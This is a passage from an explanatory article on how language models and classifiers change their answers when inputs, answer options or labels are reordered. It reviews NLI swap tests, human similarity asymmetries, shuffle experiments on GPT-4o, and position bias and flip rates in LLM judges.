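| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 85.6 → 8.0 | 74.0 → 58.0 | 65.9 → 58.9 |
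| InferSent | 88.0 → 8.7 | 85.9 → 68.2 | 79.5 → 71.2 |
| DGA | 85.4 → 42.2 | 71.1 → 65.0 | 70.0 → 61.9 |
| ESIM | 88.4 → 32.4 | 86.1 → 70.1 | 80.1 → 72.0 |
| KIM | 89.5 → 9.5 | 84.5 → 79.6 | 78.1 → 67.5 |
| ADV | 85.4 → 86.0 | 75.1 → 64.6 | 70.5 → 50.7 |

Accuracy on contradictions fell for every model, by 4.9 to 17.7 points. The flip rates must be at least as high as these drops, since some flips don't lower accuracy.

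The entailment column shows why a swap test needs pairs whose correct label is the same in both orders. ADV, a model trained on extra examples built from logical rules, still answered "entailment" on 86.0% of the switched entailment pairs. Most of those answers are probably wrong, just as it would be wrong to say that "a dog is running" entails "a brown dog is running". Counting unchanged labels as correct would have raised ADV's score and lowered that of KIM, which changed its answer as it should.

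The neutral column is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral pair can change its label when the sentences are swapped, for example with the premise "I bought books" and the hypothesis "I bought 5 books". They assume that this is rare, because most of the models lost similar amounts of accuracy on neutral pairs and contradictions. That argument is circular, since it uses the models under test to check the labels. It also fails for KIM and ADV, which lost about twice as much accuracy on neutral pairs as on contradictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that changed labels may be part of the reason.

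Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, restricted the rule to contradictions and checked whether a model's predictions agreed with each other, which requires no correct labels. They ran a BERT classifier on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of image captions, each in both orders. The classifier broke the rule if it predicted "contradiction" in exactly one order. It did so on 18.1% of all pairs, or 59.6% of the pairs it labeled a contradiction in at least one order. Of the early tests, this one comes closest to measuring self-contradiction.

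Li and colleagues describe the second figure as a 60% chance that a contradiction in one order becomes something else in the other, but their own formula gives a lower chance. Out of 100 pairs, about 30 received the contradiction label at least once, 18 in only one order and 12 in both. Counting the 12 pairs twice gives about 42 contradiction labels, of which 18, or a little over 40%, disappeared when the order was switched.

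This is still much higher than the rate in BECEL, where a BERT model of the same size changed its label on 12.1% of SNLI contradictions. The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses to contradict their premises, while Li and colleagues combined captions at random within a topic. It is often unclear whether two such captions could describe the same scene, so many of these pairs may be borderline.

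Goodwin and colleagues avoided ambiguous sentences by inventing a language. Its sentences follow a fixed template and combine familiar words such as "all", "some" and "don't" with nouns and verbs the model has never seen, as in "All blickets wug". Whatever "blickets" means, "All blickets wug" entails "All red blickets wug", and the relation is also known when the two sentences are switched. They reversed each pair a model had labelled correctly and checked whether the new answer was also correct. The test could include entailments because the expected answer after the switch was the opposite entailment.

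Four small neural networks were 93% to 96% accurate on new sentences made from known words. When the order of the two sentences was reversed, the networks were right on at least 87% of pairs for every relation except negation. On negation pairs, where exactly one of the two sentences is true, they were right only 57% to 67% of the time, which rose to 66% to 84% with about nine times as much training data. The results varied greatly from one group of invented words to another, although new words should make no difference to a relation that depends on "all" and "don't". These networks are far simpler than a chatbot, but their errors can't be due to disputed labels.

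### Tagging each sentence with its role

Another solution is to switch the texts without changing the question. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) did this in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* with CALUM, a test they built a year before BECEL. Each sentence starts with a tag for its role, such as "Premise:" or "Hypothesis:", and the tag moves with the sentence. The correct answer therefore stays the same for every pair, including entailments and neutral pairs.

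Jang and colleagues trained classifiers on the original order and measured how often each one gave the same label after a switch. They used three entailment tasks and two paraphrase tasks. MNLI, also called MultiNLI, has the usual three labels, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The table shows the percentage agreement between the two orders for three of the classifiers and for five human annotators.

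| | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 64.3 | 81.8 | 59.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Electra-large | 63.3 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 97.1 | 92.6 |
| T5-large | 85.7 | 94.5 | 87.1 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| People | 96.0 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 98.3 | 91.9 |

RoBERTa-large, a classifier from the same family as BERT, gave the same label in both orders for 93.9% of MRPC pairs but only 64.3% of MNLI pairs. When Jang and colleagues kept the order and changed only the format, replacing the colons in the tags with brackets, the label stayed the same for 98.9% of MNLI pairs.

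Jang and colleagues suggest that paraphrase tasks teach a model to capture meaning, which makes it more robust. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers didn't use the tags. The premise always came first in training, so the tags added no information beyond position. If a model learned to treat the first sentence as the premise, switching the sentences would make it answer the reverse question, which has the same answer for paraphrases. On MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, a perfect model of this kind would change its answer on most entailments and keep it on most other pairs. Its agreement would be about two thirds, close to RoBERTa-large's 64.3%.

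If this explanation is right, CALUM penalises the behaviour that Wang and colleagues wanted to see. A model should change its answer when the sentences in an entailment pair switch places, unless the sentences are tagged. The low MNLI scores would then show that the models did not learn what the tags mean, which is unsurprising because they were trained on one order.

Order sensitivity is harder to justify this way on QNLI, because a question can be distinguished from a statement without a tag. RoBERTa-large classified a sentence calling Tesla "asocial" as answering the question of which word described his sociability, but it classified the same pair as a mismatch when the sentence came first.

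T5-large did much better when the sentences were switched. Jang and colleagues used a version already trained on all five tasks together. They suspected that the paraphrase tasks had helped, so they trained other models on entailment and paraphrase tasks together. RoBERTa-base's agreement rose from 66.4% to 86.5% on RTE but only from 60.3% to 65.4% on MNLI, so on MNLI it may still not have been using the tags. T5-large seems to have used them, and it depended on their exact form. When brackets replaced the colons, it often produced text that wasn't a label, and its agreement on RTE and MRPC fell to zero.

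The human figures are based on only about 150 comparisons per task, because each of the five annotators answered 30 questions per task in both versions. Some answers are probably missing, since neither 91.9% nor 98.3% is a possible share of exactly 150. The gap between people and RoBERTa-large on MNLI, 96.0% against 64.3%, is still far too large to be chance. On MRPC, people agreed with themselves slightly less often than RoBERTa-large did, but the sample is too small to show which is more consistent.

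People were inconsistent on 8.1% of the MRPC pairs, apparently far more often than in the same team's later test for BECEL, so it is uncertain how often people change their minds about paraphrases. Their consistency also seems to have little to do with their accuracy. CALUM's annotators matched the official MRPC labels only 59.3% of the time, against 84.4% for RoBERTa-large, even though their own answers were mostly consistent.

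Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment in Korean. Four classifiers gave the same answer in both sentence orders for 49% to 56% of entailment pairs and 85% to 94% of paraphrase pairs, while Korean speakers did so for 94% to 100%. The difference between the two kinds of task is therefore not limited to English.

### Similarity ratings in people and models

Even a question that sounds symmetric can get different answers when the two things being compared are switched. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati asked people to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 0 to 20. For example, one group rated how similar North Korea is to China, and another rated how similar China is to North Korea. The ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

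Tversky and Gati explain this by the direction of the comparison. In "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the standard, and people usually choose the more prominent thing as the standard. The country named first also affects which features people consider. North Korea brings to mind its political system and location, which it largely shares with China. China also brings to mind its size and economy, which North Korea doesn't share. If North Korea had six relevant features and China twelve, with four in common, the shared features would make up two thirds of North Korea's but only one third of China's.

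Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They used all 21 pairs, four temperatures and three wordings of the question, for 96 combinations of model, temperature and wording. For each combination, they tested whether the average score was higher with the less prominent country first. They also put both orders into a single prompt, expecting the scores to match because people generally think of similarity as symmetric.

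They report nine combinations with a significant effect in the single-order test and no significant difference when both orders were in one prompt. Their table lists only eight:

| Model | Wording | Temperature (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | the degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 (0.035) |
| Llama 2 13B | the degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 (0.036), 1.5 (0.034) |
| Llama 3 8B | is A similar to B? | 0.001 (0.022), 0.5 (0.018) |
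| Llama 2 70B | how similar are A and B? | 0.5 (0.017) |
| Mistral 7B | how similar are A and B? | 1.0 (0.024), 1.5 (0.046) |

This is weak evidence of a human-like effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of 96 tests would be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in ten, and none of the results remains significant after a standard correction for 96 tests. The pattern is also unstable, since GPT-4 showed the effect with the wording closest to the original study at only one of the four temperatures. Uprety and colleagues call GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B aligned with people in these settings, but also conclude that the models mostly show no significant asymmetry.

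That conclusion is about the average direction of the effect. Individual scores did change with order in all eight models, but as with position bias and flips, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Some of these changes may also be noise, since the experiment has no repeat control.

When both orders of a sentence pair were in one prompt, GPT-4 and the two Llama 3 models gave them the same score, for every pair, temperature and wording. The two scores may not be independent, because the first is already in the model's context when it generates the second.

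### Whether human asymmetry excuses a flip

A model might decide whether two texts mean the same thing by judging how similar they are and answering "yes" above some threshold. If its similarity judgments depended on order, as people's do, switching the texts would change its answer for pairs close to the threshold. This is plausible for MRPC, whose labels allow some differences in detail. The pizza pair, for example, counts as "equivalent" even though only one sentence mentions pepperoni.

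Tversky and Gati's explanation also predicts that two texts will seem more similar when the less detailed one comes first. ChatGPT's flip on the diocese settlement fits this prediction, because it answered "equivalent" when the sentence with the undisclosed sum came first. The pizza flip does not fit, because ChatGPT accepted that match only when the more detailed sentence came first.

But even if the explanation were right, it would not justify the flips. Tversky and Gati found a difference between two groups' average ratings on a 21-point scale. Each person rated a pair in only one order, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. Ratings of 12 and 13 can also both be reasonable, unlike "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. When CALUM's annotators answered yes-or-no questions about paraphrases in both orders, they gave the same answer at least 91.9% of the time.

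Whether order should matter also depends on the wording of the question. "North Korea is like China" can mean that North Korea has China's typical features, which is a different claim from saying that China has North Korea's. But "These two sentences mean the same thing" makes the same claim whichever sentence comes first.

Uprety and colleagues suggest that human-like order effects might be welcome in some applications, such as dating or mental health support, but not in a shopping assistant. If one customer asks whether phone A is similar to phone B and another asks whether phone B is similar to phone A, both should get the same answer. The case for ignoring order is even stronger with paraphrases, because whether two sentences mean the same thing doesn't depend on which comes first.

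## GPT-4o, and how average scores hide flips

Jang and Lukasiewicz compared ChatGPT's two answers to each pair. Many other experiments report only a model's average score in each order. That average can stay the same even when a large share of the individual answers change. In early 2025, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, released the year before, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on five datasets, in their published order and again in a shuffled order, and reported only the average scores.

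MRPC, with 1,725 pairs, is the only dataset with an order-invariant question about two texts. WebGPT contains 1,958 pairs of answers to a question, and the model must predict which answer a person would prefer, or choose "No Preference". In MSMARCO, the model picks the passage that best answers a search query from a list of up to ten. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and MedMCQA is a medical one. The researchers shuffled the answer options in both.

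### What F1 measures

The researchers report F1, which combines two measures of correctness. On a yes/no task, precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" pairs that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On MRPC, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72 after the shuffle, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. On WebGPT, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.51. The table shows the F1 scores before and after the shuffle on the other three datasets.

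| Dataset and prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| MSMARCO, no worked examples | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| MSMARCO, worked examples | 0.48 → 0.44 | 0.47 → 0.42 |
| MMLU, no worked examples | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| MMLU, worked examples | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| MedMCQA, no worked examples | 0.768 → 0.762 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| MedMCQA, worked examples | 0.758 → 0.757 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

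The researchers also express each change as a percentage, but they mostly divide by the shuffled score instead of the original, which makes the drops look slightly larger. For example, a fall from 0.48 to 0.43 appears as 11.6%, although it is 10.4% of the original score.

GPT-4o's two-point drop in F1 on MRPC reflects how well its answers match the correct labels. ChatGPT's 13% flip rate measures how often its answer changed when the sentences were switched, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the newer model is much less sensitive to order.

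### How many flips an average can hide

The problem is easiest to see with accuracy. Let a be the share of pairs that a model labels correctly in the original order, b the share it labels correctly after the switch, and r the share it labels correctly both times. Then a − r of the pairs go from right to wrong, and b − r go from wrong to right. On an order-invariant task with two labels, every flip is one or the other, so

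flip rate = a + b − 2r.

The accuracies a and b limit r to a range but don't determine it. The largest r can be is the smaller of a and b. It must be at least a + b − 1, because the share of pairs labelled correctly at least once is a + b − r, which can't exceed 1.

If the model is 70% accurate in both orders, it gets 30 out of 100 pairs wrong in each order. The flip rate is 0% if those are the same 30 pairs and 60% if the two sets don't overlap, so r, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. If the errors in the two orders were unrelated, the flip rate would be 42%, but it is probably lower because a pair that is hard in one order tends to be hard in the other.

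If we treat the MRPC scores as accuracies, which is only roughly right, GPT-4o's flip rate could be anywhere from 2% to 54%, and the mini model's from 0% to 66%. Both ranges include ChatGPT's 13%, but they also include a rate four times as high.

The range is even wider with more than two labels, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. With scores of 0.56 and 0.51 on WebGPT, the mini model could have changed its choice on anywhere from 5% to 93% of the pairs.

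GPT-4o scored 0.83 on MMLU in both orders without worked examples, but changes in different subjects cancelled out. When the researchers broke down selected MMLU results by subject, scores fell in some, such as abstract algebra and machine learning, and rose in others, such as philosophy and world religions. An unchanged average is therefore poor evidence that the answers stayed the same. The researchers found no pattern in which subjects rose or fell, and there may be none, since scores on small groups of questions are noisy.

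Rewording experiments do compare individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by 0% to 5%, but up to 23% of the questions went from right to wrong or the reverse. Up to 47% of the groups of reworded questions contained conflicting answers, although this figure is higher because there is more than one chance for a conflict in each group.

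Accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of questions, each consisting of a base question and logical reformulations of it. GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent within only 60.3% of the families. With its reasoning setting on high, its accuracy on the base questions fell to 96.0% and its consistency rose to 85.4%. The first result is compatible with the limit above, because that limit depends on accuracy on both versions of a question and the 98.9% covers only the base questions.

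### Whether shuffling really lowers accuracy

The researchers conclude that shuffling almost always lowers accuracy. In the table, the score falls in ten of the twelve comparisons, stays the same in one and rises in one. The four comparisons for each dataset take their questions from the same source, so the ten drops are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. Two of the drops, both for GPT-4o on MedMCQA, are smaller than one point.

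The researchers report no significance tests, and the published averages aren't enough to carry one out. If the switch has no overall effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The difference between the two counts then has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of flips. On MRPC, a two-point drop in accuracy would be a net loss of about 35 right answers. If 13% of the 1,725 pairs flipped, as with ChatGPT, the standard deviation would be 15, and a loss of 35 would be unlikely to be chance. If 30% flipped, the standard deviation would be 23, and chance could easily explain it. The dividing line is a flip rate of about 18%. (Because the published scores are rounded, the real drop could also be anywhere from one to three points, which moves the line a long way in either direction.)

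The mini model's drop on WebGPT is more convincing. A five-point drop in accuracy would be a net loss of about 98 correct answers, which would be 2.3 standard deviations even at the highest possible flip rate.

This kind of test can only show whether accuracy changed. *Say It Another Way* (2025), which ran paired tests on reworded questions, warns that a non-significant result doesn't mean a model is insensitive to the rewording. On MMLU, the models in that study changed their answers but gained about as many right answers as they lost.

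If shuffling does lower accuracy, the cause is unclear, as it was for the right answers ChatGPT lost on WiC. The researchers suggest that models learn to process text in a particular order, so shuffled input is unfamiliar. This is plausible for a list of options the question writer deliberately arranged, but less so for two news sentences with no natural order. They also mention contamination, meaning that the training data included the test items in their published order. This could apply to all five datasets.

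Position bias could produce the same result. Suppose a model tends to choose the first answer, and people preferred the first answer in more than half of the published pairs. The bias would then raise the model's score in the published order and lower it after a switch. If people had preferred the second answer more often, switching would have raised the score instead. The drop would therefore depend as much on the arrangement of the dataset as on the model.

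In some cases, the shuffle also changed more than the order of the texts. In one MSMARCO example, the published list had blank entries at positions 9 and 10, while the shuffled list had them at positions 2 and 7. In multiple-choice exams, an option such as "all of the above" makes less sense when it comes first. Neither problem arises with MRPC, where GPT-4o lost two points and the mini model lost none.

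### Longer inputs and harder questions

The researchers also claim that shuffling lowers scores more when inputs are longer. Their results broadly fit this claim, since scores drop four to five points on MSMARCO, with its ten passages, and mostly less on the multiple-choice exams.

But MSMARCO also differs from the exams in other ways. It has more options, it contains blank entries, and both models get about half of its questions wrong, so many may be borderline for them. A better test would sort the items within one dataset by length and compare their flip rates.

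Prompts with worked examples are longer than prompts without them, so comparing the two gives a rough check on whether prompt length matters. On MSMARCO, adding the examples left the drops unchanged, at four points for GPT-4o and five for the mini model. On MMLU, the mini model lost three points without examples and gained one with them. Total prompt length therefore doesn't seem to explain the drops, although the length of the texts being compared still could.

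The researchers also suggest, more cautiously, that models pay more attention to content on complex tasks and so become less sensitive to order. Their evidence is mixed. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed on either exam, but the mini model lost two points on MedMCQA, which they describe as particularly challenging for it. None of these figures are flip rates, so GPT-4o's individual answers on the exams may still have changed.

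### Reordering the list of labels

A much larger figure for ChatGPT comes from an experiment that reordered the labels instead of the texts. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, gave gpt-3.5-turbo one text and a list of possible labels, and asked which label applied. They shuffled the list twice for each text and counted how often the chosen label changed.

| Task and dataset | Answers that changed |
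|---|---|
| Relation extraction, TACRED | 87.9% |
| Relation extraction, TACREV | 85.9% |
| Relation extraction, Re-TACRED | 88.6% |
| Emotion, GoEmotions | 69.3% |
| Customer intent, Banking77 | 35.7% |
| Topic, 20 Newsgroups | 34.1% |
| User intent, MASSIVE | 32.8% |

Relation extraction means identifying how two things in a text are related, for example as employer and employee. TACRED has 42 labels, so a model that picked one at random each time would change its answer 97.6% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes/no question. This difference alone makes it wrong to compare 87.9% with the 13% for paraphrases.

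Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between the datasets to difficulty. They argue that ChatGPT understands less of the text in relation extraction and so depends more on the order of the labels. This fits the earlier finding of Ok and colleagues that flips are more common on borderline questions. The number of labels doesn't explain the differences, because Banking77 has 77 labels and a much lower flip rate than TACRED.

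They set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness but don't report how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated. Their other main result partly makes up for this. ChatGPT chose labels near the top of the list more often than labels further down. Each label was equally likely to appear anywhere in the list, so random changes alone would not produce this bias. The order of the labels must therefore have affected some answers, though the bias doesn't show how many. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step barely reduced the bias.

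The paper contrasts ChatGPT with a fine-tuned BERT classifier, which changed none of its answers when the list of labels was shuffled. Shuffling can't affect this kind of classifier, because it has a fixed output for each label and doesn't receive a list of labels as input. It could still be sensitive to the order of two input texts, as Kumar and Joshi's classifier was.

### Newer models on symmetric tasks

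No one seems to have directly followed up on the flip rates measured for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on paraphrases and word senses. No swap test of a 2025 or 2026 chatbot on paraphrases, duplicate detection or record matching appears to have reported how many individual pairs flip, though several experiments come close.

*ECon* (2024) asked models whether two pieces of evidence contain conflicting information about a question. The order of the evidence shouldn't affect the answer, but the models were sensitive to it. The paper reports accuracy in each order, which limits the range of possible flip rates but doesn't give the exact rate.

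Two other studies measure whether a model's answers are stable, not whether they depend on order. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, whether two pieces of code are identical or similar. It found that temperature had little effect on F1 or the consistency of the responses. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) uses models to decide whether two records describe the same real-world entity, such as one customer entered twice in a database, and measures their agreement over repeated runs. Repeated runs provide the control that the ChatGPT experiment lacked, but they can't replace a swap test.

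The record-matching study acknowledges a related weakness. It queries the model about each pair separately, so nothing makes the answers consistent across the whole database, for example by allowing each record only one match. Separate queries also don't ensure that the model gives the same answer for both orders of a pair, which is an even simpler requirement.

Researchers who have already run both orders could report the flip rate with almost no extra work, just by comparing their saved answers. For newer models, reported flip rates come mainly from preference tasks.

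## Twenty-one models asked which of two answers is better

Developers often compare two chatbots by showing a judge model an answer from each and asking which is better, because this costs much less than asking people. The practice spread after 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations for comparing chatbots. They found that GPT-4's choices matched people's preferences well overall, but that judge models had a position bias. That year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that reordering the answers could reverse a ranking.

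In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) put the flip rates in earlier research at 25% to 50%. They tested 21 judge models, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026.

### Three sets of answers

The answers came from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs with verdicts from human experts, and the judge could choose A, B or a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs on mathematics, coding, writing and analysis, with labels based on correctness instead of taste. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

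RewardBench's standard loading program always puts the preferred answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would score 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to prevent this, but ran swap tests only on the other two benchmarks.

All 21 judges compared the MT-Bench answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues used these verdicts to calculate each judge's position bias, which they define as how far the share of verdicts won by the answer shown first is from one half. It runs from 0 to 0.5 and doesn't show which position the judge favoured. Seventeen of the judges also compared the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times in each order, which gave flip rates and a repeat control.

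Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero throughout. They turned off or restricted reasoning in most of the models that normally reason before answering, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
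| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
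| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |

The other four judges have no reported flip rates. Among them, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002, the lowest of all 21 models, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Mixtral 8x22B had biases of 0.045 to 0.058.

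The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, but the two best judges flipped less on JudgeBench. Accuracy probably explains much of this. Of the 17 judges in the table, the three most accurate on JudgeBench (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) flipped the least there, and the three least accurate (Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini) flipped the most.

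Part of this connection arises because accuracy limits how often a judge can flip when it must choose between a right and a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs, so if it was equally accurate in both orders, it could have flipped on at most 8.8%. GPT-4o mini was right on 67.6%, so under the same assumption its limit was 64.8%. A judge that can work out the correct answer also has a strong preference for it, which a position effect is less likely to overturn.

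On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human experts on 78.8% to 85.1% of the pairs where the experts chose a winner. Their flip rates varied more, from 3.5% to 18.9%, so judges that agree with people at similar rates can differ in how sensitive they are to order.

### What a position bias implies about flips

Without ties, the two measures are connected by a simple formula. Let f₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first position in both orders, and f₂ the share on which it picks the second position both times. These are the two kinds of flip, so the flip rate is f₁ + f₂. On every other pair, the judge picks the same text twice, and so picks each position once. The share of verdicts that go to the first position is therefore

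f₁ + (1 − f₁ − f₂)/2 = 1/2 + (f₁ − f₂)/2,

and the position bias is the distance of this share from one half:

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2.

The difference between f₁ and f₂ can't be larger than their sum, so the flip rate is at least twice the position bias. A bias of 0.10 means at least 20% of pairs flipped. The rate would be exactly 20% if all flips favoured the same position, and 40% if 30% of pairs flipped towards the first position and 10% towards the second.

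A model with a bias of zero can still flip any number of times, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a bias of 0.004 on MT-Bench, but Kimi flipped two and a half times as often.

However, the reported figures for nine of the 17 judges break the rule on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 should mean a flip rate of at least 38.4%, but its reported rate is 18.9%. GPT-5.4 should have flipped on at least 16.6% of pairs, but its reported rate is 11.4%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

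Ties are one possible reason. If a judge has no position preference and calls 10% of the pairs a tie in both orders, the first answer wins 45% of the verdicts, 0.05 away from one half, even though the judge never flips. If Norman and colleagues counted ties this way, their bias figures partly measure how often a judge declares a tie. The flip rates are easier to interpret because they count changes within individual pairs.

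### Repeating an answer is different from ignoring order

Qwen 3 8B had the highest position bias, but its judgments were also the most consistent across repeated runs. Norman and colleagues measure this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when the runs always agree. Qwen scored 0.992 on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest bias and the second-highest alpha, 0.988. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high consistency and high bias the consistency–bias paradox.

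Repeating a question gives the model the same input, so at temperature zero it should produce nearly the same output, whereas switching the answers changes the input. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time a question was repeated, but it would change its verdict on every pair when the answers were switched, giving it the largest possible bias, 0.5. For the same reason, running a biased judge many times in one order and taking a majority vote only makes its biased verdict look more certain.

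The repeated runs also show how many of the flips could be noise. Norman and colleagues report how often a single run agreed with the majority verdict for its pair. Ten of the judges had three runs. When one of the three runs disagrees with the other two, one run in three departs from the majority, but two of the three comparisons between runs show a disagreement. For these judges, two runs in the same order therefore disagree twice as often as a single run departs from the majority, ignoring the rare case of three different verdicts. For judges with five runs, they disagree at most twice as often. The table compares these repeat disagreements with the flip rates.

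| Judge | Repeat disagreement, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Repeat disagreement, JudgeBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | at most 1.0% | 18.9% | at most 2.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | at most 5.0% | 12.7% | at most 12.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.4% | 18.1% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6% | 8.8% | 12.4% | 18.8% |
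| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Almost all of Qwen's flips must come from the switch. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict no more often after a switch than after a plain repeat, so there is no sign that order affected it on either benchmark. MiniMax M2.7 flipped nearly as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but well over half of its flips could be noise. Random flips would fit its low position bias of 0.020, since they favour neither position.

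DeepSeek V3.2's results support the suspicion about ties. On MT-Bench, swapping the answers changed its decision barely more often than repeating the run did, which suggests that order had little effect. Yet its position bias of 0.094 was the third highest of the 21 judges.

Random variation between runs matters more at higher temperatures. *The Coin Flip Judge?* put each of its 29 questions to GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that question, and on 28% of the questions the share was above 20%. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

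The paper attributes the remaining changes to small irregularities in how OpenAI's servers run the models. But it also reports that the order of the two answers varied randomly between trials, which could have the same effect. A deterministic judge that always chose the first position would split its votes about equally between the two texts. GPT-4.1 mini split 50–50 on one question at temperature zero.

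### The favoured position can change

A study of news summaries suggests that position bias depends heavily on the task, rather than being a model's fixed preference for the first or second answer. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. The researchers asked three judge models which summary was better, in both orders and at temperature zero, and told them to answer with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie.

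| Judge | Chose the first position twice | Chose the second position twice | Other inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The results table doesn't give the number of pairs judged, but the dataset contains 1,000. If each judge compared all of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on about 91%, GPT-4o mini on 33% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 14%. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. Haiku's position bias calculated from these counts would be about 0.40, nearly ten times its 0.041 on MT-Bench.

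Zhang and colleagues also estimate the size of each judge's lean. In their model, θ measures how much better one summary is than the other, and β measures how strongly the judge favours the first position. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds of choosing summary A are

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and

2θ − 2β when A comes second.

This is the same split into preference and position effect as before, with one β for all of a judge's verdicts. The judges gave only letters, not probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues estimate β from the pattern of verdicts over many pairs.

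Zhang and colleagues estimate β at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A negative β means the model favours the second position. When two summaries are equally good, θ is zero and the odds of choosing the second are e^(−2β) to 1, or about 110 to 1 for Haiku, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues can't rule out a β of zero for DeepSeek.

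Closely matched summaries could explain part of the difference between Haiku's results on the two benchmarks, since position decides more verdicts when the judge's preference is weak. The prompts also differed, and requiring a single-letter answer may have had its own effect. Because both the task and the prompt differed between the studies, the results don't show which mattered more.

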